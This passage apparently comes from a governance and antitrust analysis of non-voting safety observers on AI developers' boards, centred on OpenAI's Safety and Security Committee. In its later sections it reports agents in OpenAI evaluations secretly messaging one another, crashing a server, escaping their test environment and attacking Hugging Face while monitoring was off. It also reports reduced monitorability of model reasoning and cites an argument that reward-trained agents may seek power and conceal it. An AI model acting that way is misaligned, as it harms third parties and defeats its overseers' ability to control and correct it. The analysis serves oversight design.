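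The liaisons on the board of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, are a closer match to a safety observer. Under ICANN's bylaws, four liaisons sit with the directors but cannot vote. Governments choose one through an advisory committee, and three technical bodies, including a committee that advises on security and stability, choose the others. Under conditions set by the board, liaisons can attend meetings, join in the discussion, receive the directors' materials and use them to consult the bodies that sent them.

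ICANN can offer this right to consult at lower risk than an AI developer could, because it has no commercial rival that might copy its next product. But the board sets the conditions, so a developer that adopted the same wording could make them so strict that the overseer received very little.

### Making the limits hold

Restrictions are easier to enforce when everyone knows in advance what they cover. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only an authorised government official can decide that new information is classified, and contractors apply that decision. The agency awarding a contract gives the contractor a guide to what is classified, at what level and for how long. Staff who mark documents receive training at least every two years, including on how to avoid classifying too much. If only a small part of a document is classified, the contractor should put that part in a separate addendum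 where possible.

A developer and its overseer could write a similar guide before the overseer's first meeting. It might protect a training method until the company publishes it, and a launch date until the company announces it. Staff would move the protected details of a board paper to an annex and send the overseer the rest. The guide would not resolve cases where the secret is the safety evidence, but it would stop managers from adding new categories of secret shortly before a difficult meeting.

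Someone outside the company also has to check that it follows the guide. Defence officials can do this because they are allowed to see the classified information. An outside enforcer at an AI developer would also need access to the withheld material. Otherwise, it would have to take the developer's word that a missing page contained a trade secret.

The enforcer needs a penalty that it is willing to use. A contractor that refuses to agree to protective measures loses its eligibility for classified work, which may be most of its business. Suspending the contractor's clearance is a milder step. According to GAO, a contractor with a suspended clearance could not win new classified contracts but could usually continue with existing ones. Even so, officials can be reluctant to act. The proxy holder who was also chief executive had concealed an earlier connection with the foreign owner, and he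 stayed in the role even after the security agency concluded that he was ineligible.

An automatic penalty would depend less on an official's willingness to act. The aerospace company's 1992 rule had such a penalty on paper, since foreign directors could not use their vetoes unless the outside security members were present. A developer's charter could similarly back a promise to show the overseer safety papers before a release, by invalidating any release vote that broke the promise. The charter should require that the overseer be invited to the meeting but not that they attend, because otherwise an overseer with no vote could block a release by staying away.

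## Overseers with ties to rivals, investors or government

The defence agreements let a conflicted director stay on the board but limit what that director sees. American antitrust law is stricter when the conflict involves a competitor. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans interlocks, in which one person, or one firm through its representatives, serves on the boards of two competing companies. A safety overseer with a post at another AI developer could break this law without passing on any secrets.

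### What section 8 prohibits

Congress passed the ban in 1914. *21st Century Section 8 Enforcement* (Holian, Rocco and colleagues, 2023) traces it to President Woodrow Wilson and the lawyer Louis Brandeis, who wrote that "No man can serve two masters".

The U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024) prohibits anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. An officer is someone the board elects or chooses, such as a chief executive, so the ban doesn't cover most of a rival's employees. It applies without proof that the arrangement harmed competition.

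The ban applies only if each company's capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly its net worth) total more than a threshold, which the Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) set at $54,402,000 from 16 January 2026. Small overlaps are also exempt. These are measured by competing sales, meaning a company's revenue from products that compete with the other company's. The ban does not apply if either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200 or below 2% of its total sales, or if each company's competing sales are below 4% of its total sales.

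These exemptions fit AI developers badly. The directors of a new laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could lawfully sit on the board of an established developer. The directors of a technology company with $300 billion in sales could too, if only $5 billion of those sales, or about 1.7%, competed with the developer's products. In both cases, the two companies might be competing to build the same kind of model.

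On the plain wording of section 8, restricting a director's vote or having them promise recusal would not make an interlock lawful, although both might reduce the information that passes between the companies. If a director was eligible when chosen and a change in a company's affairs later creates an interlock, the director has a year before the ban applies.

### Interlocks and information exchange

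While section 8 concerns the posts a person holds, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It could apply to an overseer with no title who carried launch dates between two developers as part of an agreement to avoid competing. Cadwalader's *FTC & DOJ* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that a breach of section 8 only requires the parties to end the interlock, whereas a breach of section 1 can lead to substantial damages or criminal fines. An interlock can also be evidence that the companies had a chance to collude.

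The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act under section 5 of its founding act, which bans "unfair methods of competition". It has long claimed that this ban covers some interlocks outside the wording of section 8, such as those between businesses that are not corporations. The European Union has no ban like section 8, according to Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2023), so the main antitrust concern there would be information exchange.

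The table shows how these rules apply to people a developer might choose as its safety overseer, assuming the companies are large enough for section 8 to apply. The middle column is an interpretation of the statute, not settled law.

| The overseer's other position | Does section 8 apply? | What else could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| University researcher with no industry ties | No | Leaks |
| Director or board-chosen officer of a rival | Yes if the overseer is a director; disputed if an observer | The overseer knows both companies' plans |
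| Ordinary employee of a rival | Not unless the rival sent them as its representative | Loyalty to the employer, and the employer's access to what they learn |
| Paid adviser to several developers | Usually not | Plans pass between clients |
| Partner in a fund with representatives on both boards | Possibly, with the fund itself as the interlocked party | The fund profits from softer competition |
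| Small shareholder in a rival | No | A financial reason to delay the developer |
| Government official who tests models | No | Divided duties, and knowledge of rivals' test results |

Antitrust law therefore restricts an unaffiliated researcher much less than a rival's director, and developers shouldn't cite it as a reason to withhold release dates or training plans from the researcher.

A safety organisation that nominates overseers at several developers could face an antitrust problem even if it sends a different person to each. Antitrust officials argue that a company can serve on a board through an agent. BCLP's *Disconnecting Companies* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that, on this view, two agents of the same organisation can create an interlock, and that the government has already acted against investment firms on this basis. Each case depends on whether the nominee really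 serves on the organisation's behalf.

An organisation could reduce the risk by choosing its nominees and then leaving them alone, but it would then learn nothing from them, which would defeat much of the purpose. Giving them instructions and requiring regular reports would make them more useful, but would also make them look more like its agents. Lawmakers who want one safety body to oversee every major developer from within its board would be wise to write an exemption.

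### Microsoft's observer seat

Microsoft had reportedly invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the time OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft then pushed for a place on the rebuilt board and received an observer seat, which went to Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president who worked on partnerships.

Microsoft gave up the seat about eight months later, on 9 July 2024, effective immediately. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board*, Microsoft wrote that the seat had "provided insights into the board's activities without compromising its independence", and that Microsoft was now confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer needed the role.

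Microsoft may also have resigned because of antitrust scrutiny. Chan (2024), in *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*, reported that officials in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the partnership. A competition lawyer told him it was easy to conclude that this had heavily influenced the decision. In the parts of its letter that the press quoted, Microsoft gave only the improved governance as its reason.

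Apple was also about to get an observer seat. Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that OpenAI planned to give one to Phil Schiller, an Apple executive. The two companies had recently agreed to connect ChatGPT to Apple's devices. After Microsoft left, OpenAI decided to have no observers, and the plan for Schiller lapsed. OpenAI now has observers again, but they come from the nonprofit that controls it rather than from a business partner.

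OpenAI replaced the seats with regular meetings to update partners such as Microsoft and Apple, and investors such as Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. It said the meetings would also ensure stronger collaboration on safety and security. Section 8 doesn't cover briefings, so a company that loses its seat can still learn a good deal from them. But it won't hear the directors argue, and the developer giving the briefing chooses what to include.

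OpenAI has also made some investors' access to confidential information depend on their ties to rivals. Altman said in a declaration, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), that certain investors in the October 2024 funding round were to receive such information on an ongoing basis. OpenAI told them it would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. A developer could put the same term in a safety overseer's contract. The contract should define the forbidden ties narrowly, because a broad clause against helping competitors could stop the overseer from reviewing another company's safety tests.

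### The government's view of observers

Elon Musk challenged Microsoft's seat under section 8 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He sued in federal court in August 2024 and added the interlock claim that November, alleging two interlocks between Microsoft and OpenAI. One was through Templeton and the other was through Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who had sat on both boards as a full director until March 2023. According to the court's order, Hoffman joined OpenAI's board in March 2018, but according to the government's account of the complaint, he was on both boards from March 2017.

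The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission set out their view of the law on 10 January 2025 in the *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025). They took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true. They argued that people cannot escape section 8 simply by calling themselves observers, because a company could otherwise send an observer into a meeting that its own director could not lawfully attend. But they wrote only that an observer "may" count as a director "in certain circumstances", and asked the court to look at the facts of each case.

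The agencies also argued that a resignation does not by itself end a claim. In *TRW v. FTC*, a 1981 case, a director had left one of two competing boards and sworn not to take such posts again, but the appeals court let the claim continue because the company might still break the law in future. The agencies added that harm can continue after the interlock ends if a company keeps sensitive information it obtained through it.

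Retained information matters for safety overseers because they may move between developers when their terms end. An overseer who leaves one board in March and joins a competitor's in April has no formal interlock, but still remembers the first company's release plans. A gap of six months or a year between the two seats would let much of that knowledge go out of date.

Officials at both agencies had raised concerns about observers before filing this statement. The statement mentions that the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the games company Epic in December 2024, and gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers, after the Justice Department looked into the arrangement. Cadwalader quotes two FTC commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, who said of observers at another company in 2020: "While they don't have a vote, they certainly have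 a say." They pointed out that observers often join confidential strategy discussions and can access important data.

That reasoning is strongest for an observer who hears everything. If a safety observer had a post at a rival but never heard about prices, customers or launch plans, the law would have less to prevent, but the observer would also be much less useful.

### Criticism and the court's decision

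The FTC's two Republican commissioners supported the filing with a reservation. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) wrote that he would have left out the argument about section 5 of the FTC Act. The agencies had included it because California courts consult section 5 when interpreting the state's unfair competition law. Ferguson replied that a ruling on California law could not affect the FTC's powers, and that the argument did not "necessarily correctly describe the law". He did not object to the argument about observers, and Cadwalader took this as a sign that the position would survive the change of administration.

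Practitioners noted that the agencies cited little case law. BCLP objected that they cited no case for the idea that a claim can continue after a director leaves because of information the director retains. For the argument about observers, the agencies relied on decades-old trial court decisions, which do not bind other courts. A developer's lawyers could therefore reasonably disagree with the agencies, but few developers would want to be the test case, particularly to keep an overseer they could replace.

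Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the section 8 claim on 4 March 2025 without deciding whether an observer can be a director. Her reason was that Templeton had left four months before Musk added the claim, and Hoffman well over a year before. She explained that a plaintiff needs a present or threatened injury to sue, and that the rule that stopping illegal conduct does not end a case protects only a lawsuit that was valid when it began. She held that later Supreme Court decisions prevented her from using *TRW* to make up for the missing injury. Musk's side argued that the interlocks might resume and submitted interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board, but she found this too weak.

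Her ruling makes it hard for a private plaintiff to challenge an interlock that has already ended. It does not settle whether a current observer from a rival is lawful, and a court might treat a government enforcement action differently.

Musk opposed Hoffman and Templeton's request to dismiss a California unfair competition claim that rested on the same board roles, according to MLex's *Musk calls dismissal of Microsoft defendants from OpenAI litigation 'unwarranted'* (2025). The next major ruling, Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025), dealt with the claims she had chosen for an early trial and did not revive the section 8 claim.

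That trial ended in May 2026. Metz and Rocha report in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead* that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Other antitrust claims remain, and Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* describes disputes over limits on OpenAI's investors, Microsoft's exclusive licence and its supply of computing power. The judge has doubted whether these claims can succeed, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and has sent the parties to mediation. Neither the verdict nor the remaining claims are likely to settle the status of observers soon.

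Developers can avoid most of the uncertainty by screening candidates before they choose an overseer. Cadwalader recommends that companies ask board candidates about observer seats as well as directorships, and consider barring people who observe a competitor's board. A developer that wanted an expert with such a seat could ask them to give it up first.

### Whether shared directors weaken competition

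Section 8 is based on a prediction that shared directors will pass on information or weaken competition. Some of the best evidence comes from Italy, which unexpectedly banned banks from sharing directors in December 2011. Barone, Schivardi and Sette, in *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking*, compared the interest rates that the same company paid to banks that had shared directors and to banks that had not. After the ban, rates at the banks that had shared directors fell by about 0.14 percentage points relative to the others. On a loan of €1 million, that would save the borrower €1,400 a year.

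The design is fairly convincing because it compares each borrower with itself, so a weak borrower or a bad year cannot easily explain the result. The effect is modest for one loan but adds up across a banking system.

In *Do Board Connections between Product Market Peers Impede Competition?*, Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas found that American companies' gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what they sell) rose by about 0.8 percentage points after the companies began sharing a director with a competitor. This is weaker evidence because companies choose their directors and may appoint a competitor's director when they already expect the market to change.

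Directors also carry practices between companies that don't compete. In *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby traced the spread of option backdating, a pay abuse in which companies pretended to have granted share options on an earlier date, when the share price was lower. Sharing a director with a company that already backdated options made a company more likely to start doing so. The increase was about a third of the average likelihood in their sample.

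These studies all concern ordinary directors, who hear about prices and strategy and can vote on them. A safety observer might affect competition less, and AI developers compete on the quality of their models as well as on price. But given the studies, the antitrust worry is hard to dismiss as a pretext when an overseer actually holds a post at a rival.

A shared overseer could spread useful safety lessons as well as bad habits. Someone who knew that one developer's monitoring had missed a certain kind of attack could ask another developer whether it had the same weakness. To keep this benefit, both developers could agree in advance to let an overseer pass on descriptions of safety failures and fixes that leave out names, dates and details of unreleased products.

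### Safety ties that became conflicts

A person can join a board because of safety concerns and later acquire a conflict of interest. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money.

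When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021.

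Section 8 would probably not have forced him out, because being married to a rival's officer is different from being one. But recusal would hardly have worked, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI on almost everything and he would have had to miss most discussions of products, research and hiring. A developer that gives a safety organisation a seat should therefore agree with it at the start on who takes over if the first nominee develops a conflict. Otherwise the organisation may lose its access just as competition makes oversight more important.

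Microsoft and OpenAI also created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft had good technical access and a strong interest in avoiding an embarrassing failure, but it also wanted to put OpenAI's models into its own products. In 2024 the New York Times reported that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed the report and later confirmed it.

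A partner's interest in launching can thus override its interest in safety. An overseer should not be the only reviewer of a release it will profit from. Enforcement also failed, and an independent reviewer could have been bypassed in the same way if nothing had stopped the model from running without approval.

### What recusal costs a government

Christiano now has a conflict involving the government because he is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models. When he became an observer of OpenAI's for-profit board, the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

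The first part is the usual remedy, because an official should not judge a company whose board meetings he attends. The second part also covers rivals' models. The announcement does not explain why, but the likely reasons are that a harsh evaluation of a competitor could help OpenAI and that he could learn from the test results what the competitor's next model can do.

This protection means that CAISI loses the work it might most want from Christiano. He has helped the government evaluate frontier models, including their national security risks, and he led alignment research at OpenAI for several years. Few people have both kinds of experience. If CAISI's other staff disagree about whether a result shows a dangerous capability, they can no longer ask him to help settle it. They also lose his knowledge of how OpenAI works when it would be most relevant.

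How much CAISI loses depends on what counts as a model evaluation. It keeps a good part of his expertise if he can still design general test methods, train colleagues and help write standards. If the term also covers test methods, he may have little technical work left. But excluding methods also carries a risk, because CAISI could later use a general test he designed to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's.

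The recusal also doesn't cover what he learned before it began. His earlier government work may have given him confidential information about other developers, and those companies have to rely on his duty not to use it. They might share less with CAISI if they expected its experts to join competitors' boards, and that would harm the government more than losing one adviser.

A government can limit these problems by requiring officials to leave government before they take a board role, with a waiting period if they have recently tested competitors' models. It would lose the person entirely, but it could hire a replacement who is free to work on every model. Keeping an expert who must often recuse themselves makes more sense when the government has plenty of other work for them and nobody comparable to hire.

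## OpenAI's non-voting safety observers

OpenAI has the nearest working example of a limited seat for safety overseers. Kolter and Christiano observe the board of its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, without a vote. The arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware each a list of commitments so that they would not object to its restructuring.

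### What the chair can see

The memorandum with the California Attorney General contains the most detailed terms. Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair must be a director of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and cannot be a director of the PBC. The chair can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives all the information the board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same rights.

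Under these terms, the chair, Kolter, cannot vote, but he can listen while the PBC's directors discuss strategy, such as prices, fundraising or the next training run. He can also sit in on the audit, pay and nominations committees. Unlike the NVCA's model agreement for investors' observers, paragraph 10 has no clause for excluding him, even for legal advice or a conflict of interest, although OpenAI may have added exceptions in documents it has not published.

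The main weakness is that the chair's rights depend on what the PBC's board receives. If executives keep something from the directors, they can keep it from the chair too without breaking paragraph 10. The word "regularly" is a smaller weakness. If the directors get a one-off paper about a large customer contract, and nobody at the company thinks it is related to safety, the chair could attend the discussion but would have no clear right to read the paper.

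The memorandum protects trade secrets separately. Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the nonprofit whatever access to research, models and employees it reasonably needs, free of charge. Any arrangement for sharing advanced research or intellectual property must be "designed to preserve the value" of that property. That requirement could justify a reading room or a ban on copying, but it would be a weak reason to refuse access altogether. If the two sides can't agree on what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

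OpenAI's published terms protect secrets by controlling how the nonprofit handles research, while letting the chair attend strategy discussions. A developer that wants to keep its overseer out of such discussions therefore can't cite those terms as a precedent.

### Where the observers' power comes from

The observer seat gives Kolter information, but his power to act on it comes from the SSC. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Paragraph 9 adds an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, and requires the PBC and the nonprofit to write that right into a contract. Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on these issues, so they can't properly resist a halt on the ground that it would cost stockholders money.

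A developer with no controlling nonprofit could easily copy the attendance terms, but it would have to separately create the power to halt releases, in its charter or a contract.

These powers belong to the whole committee, and the observers are probably a minority of it. Peters reported in September 2024 that the SSC's other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. All three are voting directors of the PBC, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). If all three are still on the committee, Christiano's arrival brings it to five members, and the three directors could outvote the two observers.

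The overlap helps the committee because three of its members have a director's full rights to the PBC's information. But most of the people who decide whether to halt a release also sit on the board of the company that wants the release.

The two observers are only partly external. Neither belongs to OpenAI's management, but both sit with its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The nonprofit also gains when OpenAI grows, since it holds a 26% stake and a warrant that will bring it more shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warned that this could bias the SSC towards speed when caution would serve the public better.

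Unlike an overseer with an ordinary director's seat, Kolter and Christiano can put safety ahead of the company's profits without failing anyone they represent. Under paragraph 5 of the memorandum, the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it serves. Microsoft's former observer on OpenAI's board, by contrast, worked for a business partner.

### Christiano's appointment

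When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September 2026, it called him a "non-voting observer" on the PBC's board but didn't say whether he could attend committee meetings or receive board papers. The memorandum doesn't settle this either, because the rights in paragraph 10 belong only to the SSC's chair.

| | Kolter, as chair of the SSC | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Seat on the PBC's board | Observer; cannot be a director | Observer |
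| PBC board meetings | Can attend all of them | Observer, with no published details |
| PBC committee meetings | Can attend all of them | Not stated |
| Papers the directors regularly get | Receives all of them | Not stated |
| Other safety papers the directors get | Receives all of them | Not stated |
| Role in the SSC | Chair | Member |

OpenAI may well treat the two men alike in practice. Kolter can presumably also share safety information with Christiano inside the SSC, since the committee could hardly do its job otherwise. But if the company asked Christiano to leave a discussion of training plans, he would have no published right to stay. OpenAI could fix this by extending paragraph 10 to every SSC member who observes the PBC's board.

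The appointment also appears to meet a deadline. The Delaware commitments gave the nonprofit one year from the restructuring, which closed on 28 October 2025, to have at least two directors who did not sit on the PBC's board, including the SSC's chair. Shortly before the appointment, Not For Private Gain complained that Kolter was still the only such director. Christiano became the second, and Stokel-Walker still described him as a director of the nonprofit and an observer at the PBC in November 2026, after the deadline.

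California's wording differs slightly. Paragraph 14 calls for one "current" director of the nonprofit, besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. A newcomer probably counts, because reading "current" to mean someone who was already a director in October 2025 seems strained, and even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, treated a new appointment as a way to comply. The Foundation's announcement contradicts the report in Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that Christiano was joining both boards as a director, which would have left the requirement unmet.

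Christiano is unusually worried about AI risk for someone a company has brought into its boardroom. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and a 15% risk within three years. He called these numbers subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

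Christiano argues that once AI systems can do all of AI research, each improvement will make the next one faster, and six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade has. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks the recent incidents show that this danger is no longer just theoretical. Very rapid improvement in capability would leave developers less time to fix the problem and make a failure much more serious.

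If Christiano is right, much of the danger arises inside the company before it releases anything. He would need to know how much of OpenAI's research its models already do, how large the next training run will be, and whether executives are prepared to slow down. Most companies would consider all of that strategy, so an observer who shared his concerns but had no access to strategy discussions would get little of the information they needed.

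### Delays and the release of Astra

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

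An overseer may learn more from the informal delays than from the formal ones. A release has to wait for the SSC's review, so executives who want to launch have a reason to answer its questions quickly. An ordinary observer who asked for more data could still be waiting for it when the launch went ahead. This is real-world support for the idea that an overseer gets better information when a release needs their consent.

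Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's performance. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee had found. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the SSC, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept. A request to hold back a model for six months while a competitor launched would be a harder test.

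GPT-6 Astra was probably the most difficult release to come before the committee so far. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use.

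Citing a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the SSC has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models like Astra. This is compatible with Stokel-Walker's account, in which the chief executive makes the decision and the SSC can intervene. Under either account, the committee didn't stop Astra's release, but it is unclear whether its members formally approved the model, attached conditions or raised no objection.

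They may also have lacked a written standard to judge it against. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides that a model is safe enough to release. It contained no specific safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without adding them. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would update the framework. Without agreed safeguards, the SSC would have had to decide for itself what was good enough, just when the company most wanted an answer.

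Another question for the committee was whether people could still follow the model's reasoning. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies in October. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, mentions in passing that Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in staff's ability to monitor the written reasoning of "Astra-class models". This gives some support to the earlier rumour that Astra was harder to monitor, but the letter doesn't state the size of the drop or whether the SSC had heard of the problem before the release.

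### What the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test of an overseer's information than any release, because the trouble built up over about two months. OpenAI had several chances to warn the SSC before the attack began on 11 July:

- In May, staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
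- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its evaluations of hacking ability.

Not For Private Gain assembled this timeline from OpenAI's statements and press reports but could not establish whether the SSC knew about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the subsequent investigation. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by mid-September. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

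One explanation is that the warnings never reached the PBC's board. In that case OpenAI could have kept every promise in paragraph 10 while its safety observer knew nothing. The advice of 27 June makes this plausible, since staff who see no need to stop an evaluation are unlikely to see a need to tell the directors about it. The remedy would be to require OpenAI to tell the SSC directly, perhaps within 24 hours, whenever a model gets out of its test environment, whether or not the board is told.

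Alternatively, the directors might have known when Kolter did not, which would be a clear breach of the terms. Or the SSC might have known and decided that OpenAI was handling the problem. In that case, more access would not have helped, but more time or technical help might have. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the dates on which it informed the committee.

Once the attack was under way, executives couldn't have warned the SSC because they didn't know about it. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on the evaluations involved. An overseer could have asked beforehand which tests ran without monitoring.

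It is also uncertain whether the SSC could have stopped the tests. Paragraph 11 specifically mentions halting a release, but these models were still in testing. Fortune (2026) reports that one was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. The committee can also require "mitigation measures", and its authority covers practices in model development, so it could probably have insisted on better monitoring. A clear power to suspend training or testing would remove this uncertainty.

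### What full directors missed in 2023

OpenAI's directors in 2023 had votes and could dismiss the chief executive, but some still complained that they didn't learn important things. Helen Toner and Shivon Zilis testified that they found out about the launch of ChatGPT too late. Courthouse News reports that former directors and an employee also said they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes.

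*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether she believed this was true, she said no. If an executive that senior could receive a false account of a safety review, a part-time observer could too. The observer's best protection would be to ask the lawyers and reviewers directly.

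Fortune (2026) reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later regretted his part in the dismissal and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Musk's lawyer put such accusations to Altman, who mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). The jury did not have to decide who was right about 2023 because it found that Musk had sued too late.

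The independent review found that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal. This is compatible with the directors' complaints, since people stop trusting someone they think is misleading them.

Kolter has a weaker position on OpenAI's board than the directors of 2023 had, but he has a power he can use more easily. Those directors could respond to poor information by removing the chief executive, and when they did, most of them lost their seats. Kolter's Safety and Security Committee can hold up a single model until it gets an answer. Waiting a few days harms the company far less than losing its chief executive, so the committee can threaten a delay credibly and often.

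### Part-time members, few staff and unpublished rules

Not For Private Gain's most practical criticism concerns staff. The SSC's members are part-time, and the group found no public sign that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. In 2025 it had argued that a few part-time directors couldn't realistically supervise a company with thousands of employees on their own. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial, report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. Those people work for the PBC, whose executives set their pay and can fire them.

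The committee also has a lot to cover. In an Associated Press interview carried by UNB, Kolter said its concerns go well beyond "existential threats". UNB's article describes a range from weapons of mass destruction to harm to chatbot users' mental health, and each of those subjects could occupy a small team.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the group's September report directly, but some of its earlier statements address the same points. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain saw this as a sign that OpenAI doesn't take the nonprofit's oversight role seriously. That may be unfair, because Taylor was asked about safety research, which the SSC doesn't need to do. Still, his answer indicates that the nonprofit had no safety researchers of its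 own for the SSC to consult.

The nonprofit has been hiring for other work. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists new heads of life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, along with a finance chief and a director of operations. It reports that the board planned to keep hiring through 2026 and was looking for an executive director. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the AI resilience work, a grant programme that includes improving model safety but does not provide staff for the SSC.

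The nonprofit can afford expert staff for the SSC. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, and ten experts at $1 million each would cost 1% of that. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must also supply the people the nonprofit reasonably needs. Staff on loan from the PBC would know its systems well but might hesitate to criticise managers they would later return to. The SSC would do better to hire its own people and borrow PBC staff only for specific questions.

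The group's other main complaint is that outsiders cannot tell how far the SSC's authority extends. OpenAI has not published the written consent of September 2024 that defines the committee's powers, the contract containing its approval right, or OpenAI's interpretation of "safety and security". The public therefore doesn't know whether the SSC must approve a large training run or a model that only staff will use. Christiano wants the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot judge the SSC that way while its powers and decisions are mostly secret.

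OpenAI must give the contract to the California Attorney General and give notice before materially changing the SSC's authority, so one outside authority can check whether the committee has the powers OpenAI promised. Publishing the scope of those powers would reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor, since it would describe who approves what, not how any model works.

Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring and naturally looks for faults, but it gave OpenAI credit for the delays Kolter described and judged that OpenAI was complying with the commitment to let the SSC halt releases. Christiano's appointment has since resolved its complaint about a second nonprofit-only director.

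### How the arrangement performs

A useful limited seat gives the overseer complete, timely information that they can check and act on. OpenAI's chair does well on completeness, at least on paper, because his seat covers strategy, committees and extra safety papers. But he can't count on seeing information that executives never give to the board. Christiano's position is harder to assess because his terms are unpublished.

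Kolter's committee reviews models before launch and has repeatedly waited for more data. There is no public evidence that it is told before a training run or a dangerous test starts. It would have needed that notice to prevent the Hugging Face attack.

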